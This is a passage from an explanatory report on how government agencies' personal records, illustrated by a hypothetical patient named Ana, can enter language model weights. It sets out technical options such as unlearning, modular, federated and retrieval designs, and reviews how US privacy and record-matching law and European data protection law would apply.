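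The correction can affect other patients too, because the weights that changed for Ana also help produce answers about them. Bogen and colleagues warn that targeted changes can alter answers to questions that seem unrelated. The ministry would have to check a sample of other patients after each correction, because fixing Ana's diagnosis might introduce an error into someone else's. The damage can accumulate over many corrections, and a busy clinic makes them every day. *MLUBench* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that a long series of unlearning requests severely degraded them.

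### Orders to destroy the model

If nobody can reliably remove the data, a regulator may be able to order the whole model destroyed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this to Everalbum, a company whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement became final in 2021. According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and the models built from its users' photos.

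According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC's order against Everalbum covered models "developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data and gave the company 90 days to comply. The FTC had used similar words in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected data from Facebook users. If the same wording were applied to the ministry, "in part" would cover a model trained on ten million tax records and a single clinic record. The wording is arguably broad enough to include a second model trained on the first one's answers.

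A South Korean case is closer to Ana's, because one organisation gave another its records to build a model. The payment company Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about 16 million users without their consent. Alipay used it to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. The country's data protection regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy the model because it had been built on unlawfully supplied data. The announced order doesn't mention the scores Alipay had already produced. According to Edaily, a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties in June 2026.

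*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes regulators and litigants in several countries taking up this remedy and extending it beyond unlawfully collected data. The FTC may be using it less. Law360 reports that the agency's 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required no deletion, and quotes Commissioner Meador as saying "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Even so, Clarifai, a face recognition company that had received about three million of the site's photos in 2014, deleted the photos and the models trained on them, though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

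An order to destroy the model is much easier to check than unlearning, because nobody has to work out what the weights contain. But every copy still has to be found, and the tax office would lose a model trained mostly on records it was entitled to use. Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to erase a whole model because one person asked for deletion. Erasing it is easier to justify when an entire agency's files should never have been in the training data. The FTC's orders concern businesses, though, so a court would need a different legal basis to order a ministry to destroy a model.

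### One module per agency

The ministry could avoid much of this by keeping each agency's influence in separate weights from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model this way. They started with a model trained on public text and gave each data owner a copy. The owner trains a new module alongside the frozen public one and never shares the data. The finished model combines the modules in each layer:

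$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i(\mathbf{x})\, M_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal representation of a word, $M_i$ is a module, and $p_i$ is the weight given to that module by a component called the router. The router uses only the $k$ modules that score highest for that word. Each module has its own row of numbers in the router, and the shared parts of the model don't change. The clinic's records can therefore affect only the clinic's module and its row, so deleting both removes their effect completely, without retraining.

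Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets, including news and computer code, that stood in for private collections. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on most other tasks. Keeping the data apart did little harm to performance. In a smaller version, the modular model averaged 47.8 across a set of tests, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on the pooled data with the same amount of computing and 51.5 for one with twice as much.

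The clinic's module can still reveal records while it is in use. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for any module trained on sensitive data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the router also exposes an average of each owner's private data, and proposes blending in public data to disguise it.

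On the five-part test, separate modules restore access control for whole agencies, because the tax office can use a copy of the model without the clinic's module. They improve correction only slightly. The clinic can retrain its own module without disturbing the tax office's, but it can't edit one diagnosis. They don't prevent joining when both modules are present, since an official can still ask where Ana works and then what illness she has. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether two modules can connect facts in a single step, but this may be possible because the router can use different modules in different layers.

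A later system gives up some of the separation for better performance. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) found that freezing the shared parts worked poorly when they taught modules new behaviour, such as following instructions. They let each module's training change some of the shared parts, averaged the results and trained the router on examples from every dataset. The model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 for retraining on everything. But if the ministry built its model this way, deleting the clinic's module would leave traces of the clinic's records in the averaged weights and the router. To remove them, the ministry would have to recalculate the average without the clinic and retrain the router. This would take fairly little computation if it had kept each agency's version of the shared parts.

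A developer can also reserve some weights for sensitive data within a single training run and remove those weights afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that restoring the knowledge after this removal took 350 steps of further training, as many as a model that had never seen the data needed to learn it. A model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered the knowledge in 50 steps.

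### Modules with keys

Some designs tie access rights to adapters, which are small sets of added weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), each organisation has a key, and the software sends each request to the one adapter that matches its key. A tax official without a clinic's key can't get an answer from the clinic's adapter. No single answer can draw on both the tax agency's and the clinic's adapters, but someone with both keys can query each one separately.

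Such keys work well for departments but badly for individual patients. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a system that groups records that require the same credentials. At a clinic, a doctor may be allowed to see only her own patients' files, and a patient only her own file. To reproduce those rules, the ministry would need a separate adapter for almost every patient. If the whole clinic shared one adapter, a receptionist who got the key could ask about every patient.

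### Federated training

In federated training, each agency keeps its files and trains a shared model on its own computers, so the tax office never receives a clinic record. Each agency sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator combines these changes and sends back the updated model for another round.

The weights, however, are joint. Suppose each agency computes the average gradient over its own records, $g_T$ for $n_T$ tax records and $g_C$ for $n_C$ clinic records. The coordinator combines them as

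$$\frac{n_T\, g_T + n_C\, g_C}{n_T + n_C}$$

This is exactly the gradient the ministry would have computed with all the records in one place. In practice, agencies often take several training steps between rounds, so the weights differ somewhat. But Ana's employer and her diagnosis still affect the same weights, and an official can ask the finished model about both.

Federated training therefore restores none of the five parts. Lookup, joining and listing work about as well as in a model trained on pooled files, and correction and access control are just as weak. Its benefit is that it creates no central store of records that an administrator could copy and link by name. Shi and colleagues note that the exchanges between participants are still vulnerable to privacy attacks, and that coordination overhead and weaker performance have limited the method's use for language models. Encryption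 can hide the updates on their way to the coordinator, but it doesn't change what the finished model has learned.

### Leaving the records in their databases

Retrieval keeps Ana's records out of training, and each agency controls what its database returns. It is the only one of these designs that again lets agencies correct a single entry and control access to a single record, and it keeps a log of what each person retrieved. If a court orders the clinic to withdraw, the clinic can close its connection the same day.

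| Design | Lookup, joining and listing | Correction | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per agency | Possible for any module in use; an official can combine answers from two | The agency can retrain or delete its module | By agency |
| Adapters with keys | Possible within one adapter; an official with two keys can combine answers | The agency can retrain or delete its adapter | By key |
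| Federated training | About the same as in a model trained on pooled files | No better than in a model trained on pooled files | None within the model |
| Retrieval | Exact, wherever the databases allow it | One entry at a time | By record and person, with a log |

The first column shows the risk in retrieval. An official with permission to search both systems can get a complete list of bakery workers with epilepsy. Retrieval makes merging easy to control but doesn't prevent it. If the law forbids the ministry to join the two systems, the databases have to block such queries.

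The databases must also enforce the access rules themselves. If the software retrieves everything and relies on the model to withhold what a user may not see, the model can disclose some of it by mistake. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* warns that shared models connected to restricted sources are prone to disclosing information against the rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* adds that permissions must limit what a model can infer as well as which records it returns. Otherwise, a clerk who may see appointment times but not diagnoses could ask the model what diagnosis the appointments suggest.

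Finally, the ministry has to control what happens to the answers. Conversations about Ana may contain her employer, income and diagnosis, already joined in one text. If staff later fine-tune the model on saved conversations, her records will enter the weights after all.

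## Would US law treat the training as record matching?

Suppose Ana is an American whose tax office and clinic belong to separate federal agencies. The most relevant laws are the Privacy Act of 1974 and its 1988 amendment on computer matching. Both predate language models, and the court decisions discussed below concern letters, photographs and ordinary databases, so applying them to model training means arguing by analogy.

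On that basis, sending the records to the training site is the step most likely to break the law. Training on them probably does not count as matching by itself, but a model built to catch benefit fraud could easily fall under the matching rules.

### What the Privacy Act covers

The Privacy Act applies to federal executive agencies. It generally doesn't apply to state and local governments or private companies, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), a survey of court decisions. If a company runs a record system for an agency under contract, the agency must make the Act's rules apply to that system. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, although a 2015 law lets citizens of certain other countries sue under parts of it.

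An "agency" can be a whole department. Congress wanted the word to have a broad meaning so that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, both part of the Justice Department, could share records with each other's staff who needed them. If Ana's tax office and clinic were two bureaus of one department, several of the protections described below would be much weaker.

The statute, printed in the Justice Department's *The Privacy Act of 1974*, defines a record as "any item, collection, or grouping of information about an individual" that an agency maintains and that contains the person's name, number or other identifier. Ana's entries in both systems qualify, but it is less clear whether the model's weights do. In *Pierce*, a federal appeals court held that a record must both be about a person and contain something that identifies that person. Reports that gave only job titles did not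 qualify, because the titles were not unique to one person. The ministry's lawyers could argue that the weights are only numbers and contain nobody's name. Ana's lawyers could answer that the model gives her name and diagnosis together whenever someone asks.

A saved answer fits the definition of a record much more easily than the model's weights do. In *Chapman v. NASA* (1982), an appeals court ruled that a supervisor's private notes can become records under the Act when the agency uses them to make a decision about an employee. If an official copies the model's answer into Ana's benefits file, the agency probably has a record about her, even if the model guessed the answer and whatever the legal status of the weights.

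### Are the weights a system of records?

Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", a group of records under an agency's control from which "information is retrieved by the name of the individual" or by another personal identifier. A group of records qualifies only if the agency actually retrieves information this way, not merely if it could.

The leading case is *Henke v. Commerce* (1996). The Commerce Department kept databases of technology grant proposals, which listed a contact person for each business. The department admitted that it could in theory search by the contact's name, but there was no evidence that it regularly did so. The court held that the databases were not a system of records about those people. In a 2011 case about body scanners, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. DHS*, the same court said that even if the agency could link names to the images,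 the challengers had given no reason to believe it had done so.

Under these cases, how officials use the model matters more than what it can do. If a clerk types taxpayer numbers into the model every day and gets incomes back, a court could find actual retrieval, and a log of the questions would be good evidence. If officials use the model only to draft letters, its ability to answer questions about Ana probably wouldn't be enough. But *Henke* suggests that when an agency compiles information mainly to investigate people, even a few retrievals by name may be enough. A fraud model would therefore be easier to bring under the Act than a drafting assistant.

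The Act's definition of a system of records covers lookup, the first item in the five-part test, but not listing. In *10 Ring Precision v. Jones* (2013), an appeals court held that a federal database for tracing firearms was not a system of records because staff searched it by the gun's characteristics, not the owner's. An official who asks which workers at Norte Bakery have epilepsy is searching by employer and illness. Unless someone also looks people up by name or number, the Act's main safeguards might not cover this kind of search, which the HEW committee called dragnet behavior.

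Outsiders would not turn the model into a system of records either, even if they extracted thousands of incomes from it. In *McCready v. Nicholson* (2006), the court held that the agency itself must be in the practice of retrieving records by name.

The decision closest to Ana's case is *Pippinger v. Rubin* (1997), about a tax service database that held information abstracted from two existing systems. The court held that the database was not a new system of records, because only the original systems' users could access it, and only for the purposes already published for those systems. A model that lets tax inspectors ask about clinic patients would fail both conditions. The ministry therefore gets little support from *Pippinger*, though the decision doesn't establish that a model's weights are "a group of any records".

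If they were, the ministry would have to publish a notice describing the system, let Ana see her record, and acknowledge within ten working days any request to correct it. An official who deliberately kept the system without publishing the notice could be fined up to $5,000. The right to see a record would be awkward to apply, because her record has no fixed form until someone asks the model a question, and courts have generally held that the Act doesn't require agencies to create records.

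### Sending the records to the training site

The Act bans an agency from disclosing a record in a system of records to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person it concerns, unless one of 12 exceptions applies. A disclosure can be "written, oral, electronic, or mechanical", according to the *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974, 2004 Edition* (2004). If the clinic copies its files to another agency's computers for training, that looks like a disclosure, even if the finished model retains nothing about Ana or the training never takes place.

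The ministry would need an exception. The "need to know" exception covers only officers and employees of the agency that keeps the records. It might let the clinic's agency train a model on clinic records if its employees needed them for their work, but it wouldn't let the clinic send the records to a separate ministry.

The more flexible exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as using a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) gives examples such as sharing employee data with payroll contractors and sending Medicare records to the Justice Department to prosecute fraud. The agency has to publish each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give the public 30 days to comment on a new one.

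The clinic collected Ana's diagnosis to treat her. Training a model to help doctors treat epilepsy is arguably compatible with that purpose. Training one to help tax inspectors is much harder to defend. But agencies draft their own routine uses and can draft them broadly. Experts convened by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the exception could allow agencies to use data in AI more extensively than intended (GAO, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*, 2026).

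Courts have sometimes read routine uses narrowly. In *Covert v. Harrington* (1987), the Energy Department had sent employees' security questionnaires to the Justice Department for prosecution. It relied on a routine use that allowed it to disclose relevant records when a record indicated a possible violation of law. A district court ruled against the department because the questionnaires did not reveal a possible violation on their face. By the same reasoning, an agency couldn't use such a clause to hand over everybody's records so that a model could find the suspicious ones. But *Covert* is a weak precedent because the appeals court upheld the result on other grounds.

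A separate exception covers statistical research. The recipient must promise in writing to use the records only for that purpose, and the agency must transfer them in a form that is "not individually identifiable". Removing Ana's name might not be enough if the dates of her clinic visits still identify her. The promise would also prevent the ministry from later using the records to decide her benefits.

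The Act does give Ana a way to find out about the transfer. For most disclosures outside the agency, the clinic must note the date, purpose and recipient, keep the note for at least five years, and normally show it to her if she asks. A court can order an agency to correct her record or release it to her, and can award at least $1,000 in damages if an intentional or willful violation harms her, but the Act has no explicit provision for ordering an agency to delete a model.

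### Training the model

Once the ministry lawfully holds the records, training on them isn't obviously a disclosure, because they go to the ministry's own software rather than to another person. But the Act defines "maintain" to include "use", so some of its rules on maintaining records still apply. The ministry may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose required by a statute or an executive order. It must also give at least 30 days' notice of any new use of the information in a system of records.

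The E-Government Act of 2002 may fit the weights better. It requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles information in identifiable form. *Access to Agency Data and Information Technology*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Jaikaran, Fiorentino and colleagues, 2025), quotes the Act's definition of that phrase, which covers "any representation of information" from which someone could reasonably infer a person's identity, directly or indirectly. Weights that can produce Ana's name beside her diagnosis seem to meet this test even if they are not records under the Privacy Act.

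The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also tells agencies to update an assessment when a change in how they merge, centralise or match information creates new privacy risks. The ministry would have to write down what it planned to do, who it would share the information with and how it would protect it, but the assessment wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

### Asking the model about Ana

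Several courts have held that information from a protected record stays protected after someone copies it elsewhere. In *Jacobs v. National Drug Intelligence Center* (2005), the agency disclosed an executive summary that it did not retrieve by the plaintiff's name but had written using information from a system that it did search by name. The court treated this as a disclosure from that system. In *Orekoya v. Mooney* (2003), another court rejected the idea that an agency could escape liability by passing on information it got from a second agency's system. If the model has memorised Ana's diagnosis and a tax inspector asks about her health, its answer could be a disclosure from the clinic's system for the same reason, even though the inspector never opens her clinic file.

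The ministry could rely on a different line of cases, about human memory. Courts often find no violation when officials reveal something they knew independently of the files. In *Doe v. VA* (2008), a government doctor told a union representative about an employee's HIV status and marijuana use. The court found no violation because he remembered these facts from the employee's appointments and had not looked them up in his notes.

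The ministry's model is a poor match for the doctor who answered from memory, because the doctor had learned the facts in conversation, while the model learned about Ana from her records. The leading decision on memory, *Savarese v. HEW* (1979), requires that a retrieval from the system of records was "at some point a source of the information". Copying the clinic's database for training arguably meets that requirement.

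Ana would still have to show that the answer came from her record. If the model inferred epilepsy from a gap in her pay and from what it learned about other patients, the clinic's file on her was not the source. Comparing models trained with and without her records could help settle this, but only the ministry could do it. In *Doe v. USPS* (2003), an employee said that his supervisor had learned of his HIV status from a protected leave form and told his co-workers. The court let the case proceed on circumstantial evidence, recognising that people in his position rarely have direct proof. Ana might similarly rely on evidence that the model named epilepsy far more often for her than for invented patients.

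### Is training a "matching program"?

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988 because it thought that agencies' matching had too little oversight. According to Jaikaran and colleagues, nobody knew how much matching took place, and people could lose benefits because of inaccurate data. The law defines a matching program as "any computerized comparison" of "two or more automated systems of records", or of one such system with state or local records, for one of these purposes:

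- to check whether people are eligible for a federal benefit program, or are complying with its rules;
- to recover payments or overdue debts under such a program.

It also covers comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records, with some exceptions.

Ordinary training doesn't look like a comparison, because the software never checks whether a tax record and a clinic record concern the same person. A court might treat a process that lets officials connect the two systems as a comparison in substance, but that would stretch the word's ordinary meaning.

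Other steps are closer to a comparison than training is. To join Ana's records into one history before training, staff have to compare the systems. Life2vec was trained on Danish registers joined in this way. Someone might also use the finished model to make a comparison. Suppose Ana applies for federal food aid and reports an income of 18,000. The model has memorised her tax record, gives her income as 28,400 and flags her application. In practical terms, a computer has compared her application with her tax record.

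The ministry could argue that it compared only one system of records with model weights, which aren't a system of records. The text gives this argument some support. But Congress wanted to protect people from losing benefits because a computer had found a discrepancy, and Ana faces that risk.

Even if a court accepts that the training compared the records, whether it counts as record matching can depend on the purpose of the comparison. The table covers the case where the records come from two federal agencies.

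| What the ministry does | Does the matching law cover the purpose? | Is it likely to be a matching program? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks incomes reported by benefit applicants against tax records, using a fraud model | Yes | Yes, if staff compare the systems before training or officials make the comparison through the model |
| Offers a general assistant that answers officials' questions | Usually not | Probably not, though an official might use it to check someone's benefits |
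| Studies how epilepsy affects employment | No, if nobody may use the specific data to make decisions about individuals' benefits or rights | No |
| Looks for fraud, if the ministry is the Department of Health and Human Services | The law expressly excludes this | No |

The research exclusion could be hard to apply to a model. A ministry might compare the tax and clinic systems for a study, train a model on the joined data, and then offer the model to benefits officers. The statute prohibits using "the specific data" of the study for decisions about individuals. If the model has memorised Ana's record and an officer relies on its answer, the ministry has broken that rule. If the model learned only a general link between epilepsy and gaps in pay, the ministry could argue that it has followed the rule, even though the officer is using the results of the study against Ana.

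The exclusion for the health department is especially relevant because that department runs large benefit programs and has strong reasons to look for fraud. The law also excludes matches an agency makes using only its own systems, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal staff. If the tax office and the clinic belonged to one department, the matching rules wouldn't cover most comparisons of their files.

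### What the matching rules require

If the fraud model is part of a matching program, the agencies must sign a written agreement. The agreement must state the legal authority for the match, list every data element, estimate the number of records matched and the expected savings, and give start and finish dates. The matching law doesn't itself authorize the agencies to share records, as Jaikaran and colleagues point out, so they still need an exception to the ban on disclosure.

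Each agency's Data Integrity Board, which includes the agency's privacy official and any inspector general, must approve the agreement. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board can renew it for one more year if the program doesn't change. The agreement must also set out procedures for returning or destroying the records. These rules suit a match that produces a list of names, which staff can delete after using it. A model trained on both systems could remain in use for years after the agreement expired, with its weights still shaped by the records from both.

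An agency must tell benefit applicants that it may verify their information through matching. Before stopping Ana's food aid because of a match, the agency normally has to check the finding independently, send her a notice and give her 30 days to contest the finding, unless the program sets a different period. Checking an income includes confirming the amount, whether she actually had access to the money, and when she had it. This could reveal that the model had confused her with another Ana Ruiz. There is an exception for limited information about benefits that the source agency has paid, if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate.

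If the fraud model falls outside the matching law, Ana loses this protection. The Privacy Act would still require the agency to keep the records it uses for decisions accurate enough to be fair to her. But that is a general standard, and she might have to go to court to enforce it after her payments had stopped.

### Tax and census records

Tax and census records have their own secrecy laws. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns, and information taken from them, confidential unless the Code authorises a disclosure. So a published routine use isn't enough to let the tax office send Ana's return to the ministry. Barnes and Bernstein mention one authorised use, in which the tax service shares return information with the health department to determine eligibility for a state children's health insurance program. That permission doesn't obviously extend to training a general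 assistant.

Title 13 of the US Code generally limits the use of identifiable census answers to statistical purposes and prevents the Census Bureau from showing them to other agencies. The Privacy Act lets agencies send records to the Bureau for census work, but it does not entitle them to get census answers back to train a fraud model.

### The intelligence agencies' rules

US intelligence agencies have guidance on whether rules for stored records apply to trained models. Under Executive Order 12333 (1981), each agency follows rules approved by the Attorney General when it collects, keeps or shares information about Americans. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on how these rules apply to AI. Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article in a national security law journal, sets out the guidance's main provisions and criticises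 one of them.

The guidance doesn't automatically treat an agency that buys a finished model as having collected the training data. That depends on whether the agency can access the data "in its original form", either directly or by reverse-engineering the model, and whether it has the authorisation and intent to do so.

If the agency fine-tunes a model on information that its rules cover, it must consult its lawyers and its chief AI officer beforehand and follow the usual controls on using, searching, keeping and sharing that information. Questioning the model may count as searching that information. If the same approach applied to Ana's ministry, the model would be subject to much the same controls as the tax and clinic files.

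Feldman thinks buying should be treated this way but objects to the rule on fine-tuning. He argues that controls written for databases make no sense when applied to weights, and uses the Defense Department's rules as an example. Those rules generally let the department keep information about Americans for at most five years before evaluating it. If the department had to delete one document it had used for fine-tuning, it might have to discard the whole model. Rules on sharing could require everyone who used the model to have clearance for all its training data. Rules on searches are written for retrieving stored records, but a model answers questions through "statistical generation".

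He predicts that cautious agencies will therefore avoid training their own models, and will instead buy commercial ones they can't inspect or connect a model to a searchable database, which he considers slower and often less capable. He proposes a safe harbour that would exempt an agency from the full controls if it showed that its model doesn't memorise, tested the model rigorously for leaks, and filtered personal information out of the model's answers. In the longer run, he wants the rules to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it, and to depend on "what the user sees".

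People can search for memorised data, which weakens this argument. Feldman accepts that models sometimes reproduce their training data but considers the risk manageable. The experiments described earlier show that, under some conditions, a fine-tuned model can return facts about individuals when someone asks about them by name. An official who types in Ana's taxpayer number and gets her income has done much the same thing as one who searches a database, even though the software generated the answer one token at a time. It therefore seems reasonable to treat questions to a fine-tuned model as searches unless the agency has good evidence that the model can't answer them.

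Deleting one document from a model is hard, but that doesn't mean the deletion rule shouldn't apply. It could equally be a reason not to train on documents that the agency may have to delete. Similarly, Feldman sees it as a defect that every user might need clearance for the whole training set, but Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft recommended almost the same rule as a safeguard.

Feldman's argument about the difference between buying and fine-tuning a model is stronger. A commercial model may also have memorised personal information from the web, which an official can ask it for. If memorisation is the reason for the controls, it's hard to see why they should depend so heavily on who trained the model. The guidance partly addresses this by mentioning reverse-engineering, which could include extracting training data. But the agency's authorisation and intent also matter, so an agency that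 could extract the data but doesn't plan to might still avoid the controls.

A safe harbour might work if it required strong enough evidence. Tight differential privacy covering all of a person's data would limit what any question could reveal about Ana's records. Passing a test for long copied passages would be much weaker evidence. Filters don't remove anything from the weights, so anyone who obtained a copy of the model could run it without them.

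The interim guidance commits the intelligence director's office to reviewing it every six months. When Feldman wrote, the office had not published a revision.

### Pooling records since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, to increase the sharing of records between agencies. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified agency records, to the extent that the law allows, and to remove unnecessary barriers to sharing and consolidating them.

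The Privacy Act lets an agency keep information that is necessary for a purpose required by statute or "by executive order of the President", so the ministry might cite an executive order on fraud to justify keeping both sets of records. But an order can't repeal the Act's ban on disclosure or the law that keeps tax returns secret, so the ministry would still need a lawful way to get the records from the tax office and the clinic.

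Congresswoman Trahan's office says that in April 2025 she asked two inspectors general to investigate whether a DOGE staff member had illegally disclosed taxpayer information to another agency. It says that in June she also questioned the Agriculture Department's consolidation of personal data about food aid applicants and recipients. These were an opposition member's requests and allegations, not findings that anyone had broken the law.

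The lawsuit over DOGE's access to Social Security records was largely about the need-to-know exception. The district court doubted that DOGE staff needed such broad access to personal data to do their work. In June 2025, a brief Supreme Court order in *Social Security Administration v. AFSCME* allowed them access while the case continued. If courts accept a general aim such as finding fraud or modernising computer systems as a sufficient need, an agency could make the same argument for letting its own staff train a model on all its records.

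Another suit, *League of Women Voters v. Department of Homeland Security*, filed in September 2025, concerns SAVE, a system that agencies use to check immigration and citizenship status. The government had connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states check people in bulk. The plaintiffs argue that pooling the records this way violated the Privacy Act. Because the case concerns searches of live databases, it raises whether the agencies could lawfully share the records, but not whether a model's weights can be a system of records.

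### Proposals to change the law

The GAO report suggests that federal guidance is far from answering these questions. At a three-day GAO panel in January 2025, 12 experts identified ten privacy risks from AI, including combining data about a person to infer something new, using data for purposes beyond the original one, and being unable to remove data from an AI system. They also listed 13 obstacles to dealing with such risks, including the difficulty of separating sensitive data from a finished product.

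GAO then checked OMB's government-wide guidance against ten of the 13 obstacles, leaving out three that OMB couldn't reasonably be expected to address. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed only two: the need for better skills among federal staff and the difficulty of expanding AI systems while protecting privacy. It also didn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider in their AI policies. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies share information about what works. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

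The panel's list of risks reflects expert opinion, and GAO did not test whether any agency's model had memorised people's records. However, GAO found in 2022 that privacy officials at 20 of 24 major agencies had difficulty applying privacy rules to new technologies, including AI. Officials at 13 of the 20 attributed this to a lack of guidance or expertise.

A February 2026 report from Trahan's office proposes more fundamental changes. Congress would regulate the purpose for which an agency processes data instead of the kind of system that holds it. Ana would then have less need to prove that a model's weights are a system of records, or that officials regularly look people up by name. A fraud model could do her more harm than a tool that answers general questions about tax forms, so it would face stricter requirements.

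The office would also abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions and replace them with specific purposes for which agencies may share records. The purpose for keeping information could no longer come from an executive order. Courts could award damages and order an agency to stop a violation. They could also recognise harms that cost the victim no money, as when an employer has learned of a woman's epilepsy but has not yet dismissed her.

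Another of its proposals would have agencies publish a single machine-readable inventory of their record systems, matching agreements and privacy assessments. Today Ana would have to look for these in separate places, and if the ministry considered a model neither a record system nor a matching program, the model might appear only in a privacy assessment. The inventory would make unannounced training easier to notice, provided Congress required agencies to list the models they train as well as their databases.

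## Would European and UK law allow the new purpose?

If Ana lived in the European Union, the GDPR would apply to the training whether or not a model's weights count as a database. It covers any "processing" of personal data, which it defines to include storage, use, disclosure and "alignment or combination". The clinic would be processing Ana's data when it sent her file to the ministry, and the ministry would be processing it when it turned the file into training text and again when it trained on that text. Each step would need a legal justification, even if the finished model retained nothing about her.

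European disputes about combining records are therefore mostly about purpose. The status of the weights matters later, when someone asks whether the ministry may keep and use the model.

### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR recognises six legal bases for using personal data. Companies that train models usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Under Article 6(1), public authorities can't use this basis when they carry out their official tasks. The ministry can't realistically get consent from a whole population, so it would probably have to show that the training is necessary for a public-interest task that has a basis in EU or national law. A statute that tells the tax office to collect tax plainly supports reading Ana's return, but it would be hard to read it as permitting the training of a model on clinic visits.

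Using her diagnosis needs a further justification, because Article 9 bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. There are exceptions for medical care, public health, research and substantial public interest, but most depend on a law that contains safeguards. Jameson (2026) notes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions neatly fits model development by commercial developers. A ministry can ask parliament for a law written for its project, but it can't argue, as a company that copies text from the web might, that it took in health data by accident.

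The tax file may also contain health data, such as an employer's note about sick pay. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, cites a relevant ruling in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under that ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and can't separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the ban.

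### Testing the new purpose

An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use it in a way incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. The table applies them to Ana's clinic record and two possible models.

| Factor | A model that helps the clinic's doctors treat epilepsy | A model that looks for benefit fraud |
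|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close | Weak |
| Context in which the clinic collected the data | Patients may expect doctors to learn from past cases | Patients speak to doctors in confidence |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which counts against reuse | The same |
| Possible consequences for Ana | Better treatment, with some risk of a leak | An investigation or the loss of her benefits |
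| Safeguards | The clinic can replace names with pseudonyms | Officials need to know who she is to act on the result |

The doctors' model has a good chance of passing the compatibility test, and the fraud model probably fails it. The ministry would have to repeat the test for the tax records, whose purpose is closer to finding fraud and further from treating epilepsy. A model trained on both systems could therefore be compatible with one set of records but not the other.

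A general assistant is harder to assess because its purpose is vague. *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that developers of multi-purpose models can't explain exactly what they will use people's data for. It cites the legal scholar Douwe Korff, who criticises the practice of training a general model on the data first and deciding on specific uses afterwards. A stated purpose of "helping officials answer questions" would be open to the same criticism. The EDPB left compatibility out of its opinion on AI models, though it said authorities should assess whether Article 6(4) applies.

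The ministry might avoid the test by calling the project research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. This could cover a project such as life2vec, but only the research itself. If the ministry later gives the model to benefits officers, it is using the data for another new purpose, and a recital to the GDPR says that nobody should use statistical results to support decisions about particular people. US law on record matching makes a similar distinction between research and decisions about particular people.

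The ministry could also ask for new legislation. Article 6(4) lets a law authorise even an incompatible purpose if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including taxation, public health and social security. A government with a majority in parliament may find this easier than arguing about the five factors. The law must still respect fundamental rights, and courts have rejected several laws that let public bodies combine records.

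### What courts have said about combining records

In *Bara* (2015), the EU Court of Justice dealt with a transfer much like the one from Ana's tax office. Romania's tax authority had sent data on self-employed people's incomes to the national health insurance fund, which used it to demand unpaid contributions. The two bodies had arranged the transfer in a protocol that they never officially published. A Romanian law let public bodies give the fund information about whether someone was insured, but the national court doubted that this included income.

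In *Bara*, the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow one public body to transfer personal data, and another to use it, without informing the people concerned. It accepted that legislation could limit the duty to inform, but held that an unpublished protocol didn't count as legislation. The ruling therefore didn't forbid the two bodies to combine tax and health insurance data, as long as they did so openly. The court applied the directive that preceded the GDPR. The GDPR has similar duties, but it excuses an organisation from informing people individually if a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects their interests. Training a model on the data without announcing it would be very hard to defend under either law.

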